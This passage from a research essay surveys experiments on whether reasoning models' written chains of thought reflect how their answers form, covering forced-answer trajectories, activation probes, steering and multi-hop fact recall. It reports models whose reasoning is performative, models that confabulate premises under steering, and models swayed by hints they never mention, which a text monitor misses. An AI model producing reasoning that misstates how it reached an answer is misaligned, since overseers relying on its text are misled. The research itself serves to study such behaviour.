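Datta and colleagues applied the test in 2026 to models trained to reason at length. They used four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. The models answered multiple-choice questions, solved mathematics problems with numerical answers, wrote search queries, and picked tools from a list. Two search queries counted as the same answer if a separate program judged their meanings close enough.

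For each trajectory they located the last switch:

t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }, or −1 if the answer never changes.

The final answer is then in place from sentence t* + 1 onward. If Tᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of sentence i, the amount of text that follows is

T_after = Tₙ − T₍t*₊₁₎.

Datta and colleagues report that on Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last switch. Both figures depend on how one treats brief changes of answer. On multiple-choice questions, the forced answer changed and changed back within a few sentences about twice per trace. Datta and colleagues regard such flips as noise and smooth them out. Under their rule, a new answer counts only once it has appeared k times in a row, and until then the previous one stands. For Qwen3-4B, the raw and smoothed results were:

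| Task | Answer never changes (raw / smoothed) | Switches per trace (raw / smoothed) | Tokens after last switch (raw / smoothed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% / 67.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 555 / 867 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% / 23.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 148 / 107 |
| Tool selection | 97.7% / 98.8% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 647 / 856 |

The smoothed token counts average 756, close to the published 760, while the raw ones average 549. The 32% also combines very different results, since the answer changed on about four in five of the numeric problems but on almost none of the tool selections. Choosing a tool from a list in the prompt probably involves little combining of stored beliefs, so the flat trajectories on that task are weak evidence for or against fragmentation.

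The token averages seem to cover only traces in which the answer switches at least once. If they included traces whose answer never changes, where all the text would count as coming after the last switch, that share would be about 98% or more in tool selection, but Datta and colleagues give 41% before smoothing. Leaving those traces out means that only about a dozen of the 1,000 tool-selection traces count after smoothing, and they make up a quarter of the 760-token average. The multiple-choice and numeric figures rest on far more traces and are safer to use.

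Smoothing can make the last switch appear earlier or later. Removing a late flip makes the answer look settled earlier. But a lasting change registers k − 1 sentences late, which may be why the count went down for search queries, where traces are short. A change within the last k − 1 sentences doesn't register at all, so if a model brought two beliefs together only in its final sentence, its smoothed trajectory would show no change in its answer.

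### A trajectory worked by hand

Suppose a model has Lewis's old beliefs about Princeton, and someone asks it which way Nassau Street runs. Here is an invented trajectory, with EW for east-west and NE for northeast-southwest:

| Step | Sentence added | Tokens so far | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 | EW |
| 1 | The question is about the main street in Princeton. | 20 | EW |
| 2 | I remember it as running roughly east-west. | 40 | EW |
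| 3 | But it's parallel to the railroad, which runs roughly north-south. | 65 | NE |
| 4 | Those can't all be right, so both lines may be diagonal. | 90 | NE |
| 5 | Then again, I'm fairly sure about the street. | 110 | EW |
| 6 | If it did run east-west, the railroad would have to as well. | 140 | NE |
| 7 | A diagonal is close enough to both descriptions. | 160 | NE |
| 8 | So the street runs northeast-southwest. | 175 | NE |

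The answer changes between steps 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The last switch is t* = 5, so the answer stays the same from step 6 on, at 140 tokens. The remaining 175 − 140 = 35 tokens are 20% of the text.

With k = 2 smoothing, the change at step 3 counts at step 4, when NE appears for the second time in a row. The return to EW at step 5 lasts only one step, so smoothing removes it. The answer now seems settled at 90 tokens, with 85 tokens, or 49% of the text, still to come. With k = 3, NE doesn't appear three times in a row until step 8, so the last switch moves to the end of the text.

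One could also count from the first time the forced answer matches the final one. That happens at step 3, after 65 tokens, so 63% of the text comes later. Different ways of counting have therefore given 0%, 20%, 49% and 63% for the same eight sentences.

Smoothing also hides brief returns to one belief, which could be part of how a model weighs two conflicting beliefs. Step 5 may be noise, but it may also be the point where the model nearly settled on the street belief.

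### How much text follows the answer

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, counted the reasoning tokens that came after the forced answer first matched the final one. These made up 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens in five reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. This method gives the same share as counting from when the forced answer last changed, or a larger one, if both use the same unsmoothed trajectory, because the first match can't come after the last change.

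In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) used the stricter definition, under which every later forced answer must also agree, and tested Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens instead of after every sentence. The share of reasoning tokens that came after the answer had settled was 54% on a set of hard problems and 64% on a broader set. In half of the traces, the answer had settled within the first 36% of the reasoning, and wrong answers also settled early.

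The model usually stated its answer much later. Lorup searched the text for statements such as "the answer is" and found that only 5% to 11% of the tokens came after the model had stated its final answer for good. Someone who relied on the wording alone would usually date the decision too late.

Datta and colleagues found the same pattern on harder questions, though the amounts varied. On problems from the 2026 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the share of the text that came after the last switch in the forced answer was 16% without smoothing and 33% with it. So in several reasoning models a large part of the text, often around half, comes after the forced answer has reached its final value. This counts against the idea that every paragraph of reasoning helps work out the answer, but it doesn't show how the model reached that answer.

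### Why a flat trajectory doesn't rule out integration

If A₀ is already "northeast-southwest", the model may have joined the two beliefs before writing, or it may never have joined them, and the trajectory doesn't show which. Researchers can look inside the network instead. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) does this to search for answers that models settle on before writing.

A trajectory of single answers can also miss changes in an answer's probability. Suppose A₀ is "northeast-southwest", with a probability of 40% against 35% for "east-west". If the next eight sentences raise the probability of "northeast-southwest" to 95%, the trajectory stays flat because the answer is the same.

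Text after the last switch may also be a check on the answer. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, and only hindsight shows that it wasn't needed. When Lorup stopped the model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy on the hard problems fell by 9.2 percentage points, because the model would often have revised its answer later. Min and colleagues found that the first answer to appear three times in a row was wrong 64% of the time, and that the model corrected 55% of these wrong answers when allowed to finish. So the model may still be able to revise its answer after the forced answer has stayed the same for several sentences.

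Lorup also trained the model on the shortest of its own correct solutions. The new version wrote about a third less, and its accuracy on nearly 9,000 problems stayed within one percentage point of the original's. Of the reasoning it dropped, 86% had come after the answer settled. But when Lorup let both versions reason for much longer, the new one solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems. This suggests the model can do without most of the later text, though some of the lost reasoning had been useful. In the Nassau Street case, a model that settles on the diagonal and then checks it against both bearings may be weighing its beliefs even if the check doesn't change its answer.

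A forced answer can also differ from the answer the model would have given on its own. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a case in which a necessary sentence always comes late in the reasoning. Every answer forced before that sentence is wrong, so the earlier sentences seem to contribute nothing, even if they lead the model to write it. Lorup found a smaller effect of the same kind. The original model solved between 9 and 32 more of the 1,276 hard problems when it ended its reasoning naturally than it would have if forced to answer at the same lengths.

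*OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that when reasoning was cut off very early, several models continued it in the part of the output meant for the answer, whereas GPT-OSS-20B gave only an answer. A forced answer that includes new reasoning shows what the model can still work out, which may be more than it had worked out by the cut. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) excludes such continuations. It also distinguishes two things a trajectory can show: whether the model can give the right answer at a certain point, and whether the answer stays right at every later point.

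Fragmented beliefs add a further difficulty, because the demand for an immediate answer is itself a condition in Elga and Rayo's sense. "Answer now" might bring up the familiar east-west belief, while an invitation to think might bring up the railroad before the model has written anything about it. A₀ would then be "east-west", and the later change would wrongly seem to come from the reasoning text. An access table would need separate rows for the two requests. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for the answer in several ways and checking whether it still changes at the same point in the reasoning.

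### A switch where the second belief enters

The best sign of integration in the text would be a forced answer that follows one fragment until a sentence introduces the other, and then changes to something neither fragment supports alone. Step 3 of the invented trajectory has this form. Before that step, the model gives the street belief's answer, and the sentence about the railroad then leads to a diagonal that neither belief contained.

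Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that real trajectories often change at a single sentence. They tested three models on mathematics, logic and science problems and tracked both the forced answer and its probability. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump in probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump's position depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 often made the jump after 13% to 23% of the text, while GPT-OSS-20B made it after 43% to 68%.

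They then altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. Before the jump, the model sometimes favored a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped it. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to pass through the same provisional answers, which suggests that these were not just random fluctuations.

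This is good evidence that reasoning text can affect an answer, at least on problems where the model needs it. Scalena and colleagues left out traces where the model was right without reasoning or where reasoning added little confidence, so their results don't show how often the model needs its reasoning. They call the text after the jump epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. That seems too strong, since changing half of the numbers after the jump still altered the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison was also uneven, because the model in those runs could still read all the correct text up to the jump, which may have protected its answer.

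A sudden jump doesn't show that two beliefs have come together, either. In a mathematics problem it may just mark the end of a calculation. The Nassau Street jump could also come from a word that triggers retrieval of the gazetteer entry. To narrow this down, an experimenter could rewrite step 3 in several ways and force an answer after each:

| Step 3 becomes | Forced answer if the text joins the beliefs | What a different result would suggest |
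|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant sentence of the same length | East-west | The model didn't need the railroad sentence |
| "There is also a railroad nearby." | East-west | A mention was enough, and the network retrieved and compared the rest silently |
| "But it's parallel to the railroad, which also runs east-west." | East-west | The word "railroad" may have triggered a stored answer |

The experimenter could also put the railroad sentence before the street sentence. If the model needs both sentences written out, the switch should move to whichever sentence comes second.

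These edits test only the immediate answer. To find out whether the railroad sentence affected the final answer, the experimenter has to let the model continue. *Thought Anchors* recommends sampling many continuations, some with the original sentence and some with a different one, and comparing how often each final answer occurs. But reasoning models often reintroduce a removed idea later, as *Thought Branches* (2025) points out, so the experimenter may have to remove it more than once.

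Suppose that 90 out of 100 continuations end in "northeast-southwest" when the railroad sentence stays in. When the experimenter replaces that sentence, 40 still do, mostly because the model mentions the railroad again a few lines later. If the experimenter also removes every later mention, only 5 do. The railroad belief therefore seems to account for 50 of the 90 answers after the first edit, but it accounts for 85 once all the mentions are gone.

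## Whether the model's internal state is committed before the text says so

The request that forces an answer may affect which belief the model expresses. A probe reads the model's activations without any such request, so researchers can use one to look for an answer before the first word of reasoning without affecting what the model does next.

### How to read an answer and how to push it

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso used one of the simplest probes, called a difference-of-means probe. For yes/no questions, it works as follows:

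1. Give the model several hundred questions and let it reason and answer as usual. For each question, save the activations at the last token before the reasoning, which in their prompts was the colon in "Let's think step by step:".
2. Average the activations over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and call the result μ_yes. Do the same for "no" to get μ_no.
3. Subtract: w = μ_yes − μ_no.
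4. Score a new question by how closely its activations x point in the same direction as w:

s(x) = (x · w) / (|x| |w|).

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If μ_yes = (4, 1) and μ_no = (1, 3), then w = (3, −2). A question with activations (3, 1) scores 0.61 and one with activations (1, 2) scores −0.12, so the probe ranks the first question as more likely to get a "yes". The labels are the model's own final answers, right or wrong, so the probe predicts what the model will answer.

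The usual measure of such a probe is its AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model answered "yes" than to a randomly chosen one that it answered "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. In the same way, w might predict the answer even if the network makes no use of it. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of w to the activations:

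x′ = x + αw.

A positive α pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". In the example, α = 2 turns (1, 2) into (7, −2) and raises its score from −0.12 to 0.95. Cox and colleagues applied the push in one layer, at every token after the prompt. Any large disturbance can disrupt a network, so they also tried equally strong pushes in random directions perpendicular to w.

### Early answers on four yes/no tasks

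They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Developers had trained them to follow instructions but not to reason at length. One task was to spot anachronisms, such as Ralph speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. In the others, the models judged whether a conclusion followed from a short description of three objects, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible.

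For each model and task, Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range over the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by removing the text | Answers changed by misleading text |
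|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social judgment | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |

In 14 of the 20 model-task pairs, the AUC was above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning. The main exception was logical deduction, where reasoning also helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the answers on that task while writing.

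That fits the averages, but it fits the individual models less well. Gemma 2 9B gained most from reasoning on logical deduction, from 65% to 90% correct, and its early answer was also the most readable, with an AUC of 0.88. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had an AUC of 0.69. One explanation is that a weak model's answers to logic questions are erratic, and no probe can predict an answer that depends on chance. A low AUC may therefore mean that the model hasn't worked out the answer yet, or that it never does so reliably.

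In every model and on every task, steering along w flipped more answers than the random pushes did. But as the random pushes grew stronger, they often changed about half the answers, as one would expect if the model were reduced to guessing. They had much less effect on the two largest models, so the effect of w was clearest there.

The reasoning that accompanied the flipped answers took two forms that Cox and colleagues had predicted, which they call confabulation and non-entailment. In confabulation, the model invents a premise. When the researchers pushed a model toward calling an implausible sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

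A language model sorted the flipped traces into these groups. In a random sample of 200, it counted 47 with invented premises and a conclusion that followed from them, 40 with true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 with both faults.

Cox and colleagues use the two forms to answer two objections. The first is that steering may change the text, which then changes the answer. They reply that in the limes case the text still supports the original answer. The second is that steering may just make the word "yes" more likely when the model writes its answer, since they kept steering up to and including that point. They reply that this wouldn't explain why the model invented a fact about Messi several sentences earlier.

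Each reply applies to only one kind of case. Steering may have led the model to write a falsehood about Messi, which then led to the wrong answer, while in the limes case it may have acted directly on the last word. An experimenter could separate these effects by stopping the steering just before the answer, but Cox and colleagues leave that test to future work. So far, steering shows that w can influence the answer, but not that the early state normally determines it.

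### An answer can be formed without being final

An answer has formed by a given point in the text if a probe can read it there, or if the model would give it when asked at that point. It is final if nothing later in the text will change it. The last two columns of the table show that an answer can be formed without being final. On anachronisms, removing the reasoning changed at most 14% of a model's answers, so the models could usually reach the same answer without it. Yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. Across all tasks, misleading text changed more answers than removal did in 19 of the 20 pairings.

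Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning the model has an answer but contrary reasoning can still overturn it. The edited reasoning never stated the opposite answer, so the models weren't copying its last line, as models often did in Garcia's experiments.

The removal test probably understates how much the models needed their reasoning. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B was right 83% of the time with reasoning and 72% without it. Removing the reasoning should therefore have changed at least 11 of every 83 correct answers, or about 13%, but none of the 50 changed. The likely cause, which Cox and colleagues point out, is that the prompt still contained worked examples with full reasoning, so the model could learn how to approach the problem from those.

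For fragmented beliefs, this means an early answer of "east-west" doesn't rule out later integration in the text. But a model may overturn an answer without weighing it. If it reads a false premise in what appears to be its own reasoning, it may just continue from that premise without comparing it with anything it has stored.

Some evidence suggests that activations also show whether an answer is final. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to tell provisional answers from final ones. On mathematics problems, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B signaled a final answer within two steps of the largest jump in confidence in 92% of traces, and too early in 6%. The probe for Gemma 4 signaled it within two steps in only 62% of traces and missed the change altogether in 25%.

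*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a small experiment on something closer to a failure to combine beliefs. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be at the car wash. In one trace, it considered the weather and the effort, mentioned once where the car might be, and moved on. This resembles Egan's example of a man who goes upstairs to use his computer during a power cut.

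Jo then used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, its answer was "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in walking and in 5 of 6 that ended in driving, compared with 17% on unrelated prompts. Jo suggests that walking is the default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it, but this is a guess because only six runs ended in driving. The method could also be detecting the general topic and missing the coming answer.

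### Reasoning models are harder to push

Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The early answer was much harder to read on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Even there, steering flipped hardly more answers than random pushes did. The researchers suspect that reasoning models settle more of the answer in the text because training rewards text that leads to correct answers.

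The choice of model may also have mattered. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left it out of the steering experiments in *Therefore I am. I Think* because they thought this design needed a different technique.

They steered two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and checked whether they decided to call an external tool. Before any reasoning, a probe could read this decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. At the strongest settings, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, while pushing along an unrelated direction flipped none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

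So early decisions in reasoning models can respond to steering, but the text seems to play a part too. On one benchmark, the strongest steering toward calling a tool flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it reasoned and 29% when it didn't. If the text only reported a decision already made, turning reasoning on should have made little difference. The steering did act on many more tokens when the model reasoned, which may account for some of the gap. The early reading also matched the one at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, so a substantial minority of decisions may have changed along the way.

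Asking a model to reason first may affect when it forms a decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares deciding at once with reasoning first when a model must choose whether to intervene in a situation. When the model had to decide at once, a probe could read the decision at the end of the prompt (AUC 0.997). When it reasoned first, the decision was about as hard to predict from the activations as from the text alone for most of the reasoning, and it became readable only at the end (AUC 0.976). So finding an early decision under one request doesn't show that there is one under the other.

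### Recall questions and hard science questions

The most detailed comparison of internal state and text in large reasoning models comes from Boppana and colleagues, who studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

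- An attention probe read the activations. This kind of probe learns which earlier positions to draw on and combines what it finds there.
- Forced answering, as in the truncation experiments, made the model choose an option.
- A monitor, which was another language model, read the text so far and predicted the answer it seemed to be heading toward. It could also reply that the text gave no clear sign.

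The attention probe was necessary because a simple probe on one token at a time did little better than chance. The simple probe predicted R1's final answer on the recall questions 32% of the time, averaged over all positions, compared with 88% for the attention probe. The answer therefore isn't readable at every token, and a probe that fails at one position may succeed at another.

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if undecided although its activations already indicate a confident answer. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe indicated that R1 was over 90% confident in one answer from the first step. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options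 three times.

To measure the gap, they compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and that of the monitor rose over the trace. Suppose the probe climbs steadily from 80% to 95% while the monitor climbs from 15% to 95%. Their slopes are 0.15 and 0.80, which gives a gap of 0.65. If both climb from 30% to 70%, the gap is zero. The results were:

| Model | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
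|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The 0.417 doesn't mean that 42% of the reasoning was performative. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would give a gap of zero, so the 0.012 doesn't mean that the text revealed everything the probe could read. On the science questions, the probe did stay somewhat ahead.

Two features of the setup might exaggerate the contrast between recall and hard science. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on recall questions, and it was less accurate on science. But forced answering doesn't depend on the probe, and for R1 it gave a gap of 0.505 on recall and 0.010 on science. Boppana and colleagues also told the monitor not to guess too early, which would make it lag, but it had the same instructions for both sets. So the contrast looks real in R1, though it is much weaker in GPT-OSS.

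Smaller versions of R1 also had less readable early answers on the recall questions. This suggests that how readable the early answers are depends on how hard a question is for the particular model, since the larger models can answer more of these questions from memory.

### Backtracking and changes inside the network

If a model writes "wait, that's wrong" while its activations have favored the same answer all along, the remark looks like narration. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every point where the text showed backtracking, a sudden realization or reconsideration. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These made up 215 of R1's 522 traces on the recall questions.

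These confident traces contained 0.020 such points per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Such points were therefore about twice as common when the model wasn't confident throughout, which is a weaker result than Boppana and colleagues' claim that they appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. Even when confident throughout, the models sometimes wrote as though they were changing their minds.

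It is also unclear whether the written change and the internal one happen together, or which usually comes first. Boppana and colleagues counted an internal shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 percentage points between two steps, then looked for a written change within a window of ten steps. R1's written changes were about twice as common after a shift as at other times on recall questions, but not on science questions. For GPT-OSS, the written changes seemed to come before the internal ones. The results also varied with the size of the window.

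In one of R1's traces, the text and the probe did change together. The question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first favored the answer that would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. This looks a lot like Lewis moving from one map to the other. The text seems to have brought up information that the model hadn't been using, even though the question named Python 3. But the model probably replaced one belief with another rather than combining them, since the rules of Python 2 don't help answer a question about Python 3.

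### What else a probe might be picking up

When a model is about to write "east-west", its activations have to contain whatever produces those words, so a probe may detect "east-west" even if the model goes on to reject it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several named candidates. Using the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict the name about to appear and another of the same kind to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time and the second only 22%, close to the 19% expected from guessing.

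They also replaced the activations at such a point with those from just before another candidate's name. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer almost never changed, so the name it was about to mention was largely separate from the answer it would reach.

This doesn't explain away the findings on recall questions. Han and colleagues tried an attention probe like Boppana's on Qwen3-8B with similar exam questions, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned. The probe could read the final answer before any option letter had appeared in the reasoning. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. Researchers should therefore test a probe on both the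 final answer and the next option mentioned, at the same position.

An early reading can also be vague. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed Qwen3-32B on twelve tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed at about 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose to 94%. On general knowledge questions, the answer was partly readable at once, but this early reading was less accurate than the model's direct answers without reasoning. Xu and colleagues think it reflects a rough impression based on familiar patterns, so it may be too strong to call some early answers "formed".

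### Which beliefs went into the answer

Neither an early probe reading of "northeast-southwest" nor an early forced answer shows whether the network reconciled the two bearings or recalled the gazetteer entry. Steering toward that answer doesn't show this either, because it makes the answer more likely without changing either belief.

Being able to read an answer from the model's internal state before it reasons is stronger evidence of integration when no single belief could have supplied that answer. Recognizing that Ralph's iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima, for example, requires a rough date for the battle and another for the phone. If the answer is readable before any reasoning, the network may well have combined the two dates without writing them out. But it could also have used a shortcut, since "iPhone" is suspicious in a sentence about any famous battle, even without either date.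 Cox and colleagues found that their direction for anachronisms was associated with words such as "impossible". They think it represents a general concept that happens to settle the question. A network could arrive at a general sense of impossibility in many ways. For contradictory beliefs, we don't have even this limited evidence.

Researchers can instead train a probe to detect what influenced an answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. They labeled an answer as motivated by the hint if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was there, and as merely agreeing with the hint if the model chose that option either way. The labels therefore depend on what the model answers without the hint, just as whether a model weighed a belief or ignored it depends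 on what it would have answered without that belief.

The experiment used only traces that never mentioned the hint. Before any reasoning, probes predicted with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 which answers the hint would sway. After the reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated answers from those that merely agreed with the hint, and did so better than a language model that read the whole text. This result is the closest any of these experiments comes to identifying which input produced an answer. But the early probes may partly detect uncertainty, since a model that doesn't know the answer is presumably easier to sway.

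Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a probe to identify which option the hint had pointed to. In one test on Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle and rose to 95% at the end. For Qwen and Gemma, the probe could identify the hinted option at the end even when the model had rejected it. So finding both of Lewis's bearings in a model's activations wouldn't show that both had affected its answer.

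Other experiments have also found that information can be readable from a model's activations without giving reliable control over its behavior. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that probes could read the carried digits in addition problems, but altering the corresponding activations didn't reliably change the sums as a different carry should. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a simple probe could detect whether reasoning was on the right track, but steering along the probe's direction didn't consistently improve the reasoning.

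A version of Mirtaheri and Belkin's method for stored beliefs would need many streets like Nassau Street, each with two conflicting descriptions in the model's training data. The experimenter would alter one description at a time and record whether the model's answer changed. The experimenter would then train a probe on those records to detect signs that the altered belief had influenced the answer, whichever answer the model gave. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting uncertainty, the experimenter would have to compare streets on which the model was equally confident.

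## Whether models can join separately stored facts without writing

A probe can detect an answer early without showing which beliefs contributed to it. Multi-hop questions reduce that problem because no single stored fact is supposed to supply the answer. Answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires one fact about Russ and another about the person Russ married. If a model has stored both facts and outputs the right city without writing any reasoning, that is evidence the network combined them internally.

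*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes such questions as chains of functions. Let r₀ take a person to their spouse, and let r₁ take a person to their birthplace. Then

e₁ = r₀(e₀) and e₂ = r₁(e₁), so e₂ = r₁(r₀(e₀)).

Here e₀ is Russ, e₁ is Russ's spouse Hay, and e₂ is Hay's birthplace, an invented city called Showing. Hay is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but doesn't appear in the question. A question that chains k functions is a k-hop question. A model could answer it by applying the functions one at a time, or it could have stored the combined result, that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, as a single fact, with nothing left to combine. *Layer-Order Inversion* treats it as an open question whether language models apply the functions in turn or recall the combined fact.

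The question tests for fragmentation because it leaves out Hay's name. The model may be able to retrieve Hay's birthplace only when the text mentions Hay, just as Elga and Rayo's Jack had to hear Beatrice Ogden's name before he could connect her with her apartment. Writing "Russ is married to Hay" puts the name into the text. Without that sentence, the network has to produce a substitute for the name inside its layers.

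### Invented spouses and birthplaces

Real facts make poor test material because the training data may already contain the combined answer. Many web pages, for example, mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 triplets, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. They taught these to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts after the main training stage (pretraining).

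For 450 of the triplets, the training data contained both single facts, plus the two-hop question answered once with written steps and once without. These examples gave the models a chance to learn to combine facts without writing the steps. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, in separate documents, and the test was whether they could answer the two-hop questions. Each training question came in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 question-answer pairs in all.

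All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. To look for partial success, Balesni and colleagues also checked how probable the correct city was in the two open models, since its probability could rise even when the model gave a different answer. The correct city was no more probable than a city taken at random from another question.

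This is one of the clearest known cases of models joining facts in the text. The models had both facts but combined them only when the name linking them appeared in the text.

The layer-order problem, in which the network retrieves the spouse too late to look up the birthplace, does not fully explain the failure. On its own, it should make only about half of the answers wrong. Balesni and colleagues also tested it directly by training Llama 3 8B on the spouses while changing only its lower layers (0 to 12), and on the birthplaces while changing only layers 12 to 24. This put the facts in the right order, but the model still failed.

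They then tried to force the first step. Whenever a training question mentioned "Russ's spouse", an extra objective pushed the layer 10 activations toward a representation of Hay. The model learned to do this for the training questions, but what it learned didn't carry over to new ones.

### When the same models succeed

The models did better when the two facts had appeared together. When the same training document stated both facts, Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning. It also answered some without fine-tuning when the prompt listed both facts, mixed in random order with the facts from ten other triplets.

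I would be wrong to read both results as silent joining of separate beliefs, though, so each needs a closer look.

When a document mentions Russ and later Showing, the model can learn to link Russ directly to Showing without going through Hay. Facts learned together may therefore already belong to one fragment. When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights, because attention can access both sentences directly.

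The most informative result came from combining invented facts with real ones. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked when that language was released. The model had learned about Scala in pretraining, but no pretraining document could have linked Scala to the fictional person. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing any reasoning first, well above chance.

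The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. If the two rates are independent, it could recall both facts for about 64% of the questions, and it combined them in somewhat under a third of those. So this model can combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps, but not reliably. Balesni and colleagues found the contrast with the results for fully invented facts surprising and did not explain it.

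### Why the second fact goes unused

A possible explanation comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities. The model saw every fact on its own. It also saw two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, while it only ever met the remaining 5% singly. The test questions combined facts in four ways:

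| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | Rises to 100% |
| Seen only singly | Used in two-hop training | Rises later in training |
| Used in two-hop training | Seen only singly | Stays near chance |
| Seen only singly | Seen only singly | Stays near chance |

Only the second fact made the difference, which Zhang and colleagues trace to what the upper layers learn. When a model trains on the single fact that Hay was born in Showing, its lower layers can find "Showing", and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers are still finding Hay, so the upper layers have to look up the birthplace. They have learned to do that only for facts that came second in a training question.

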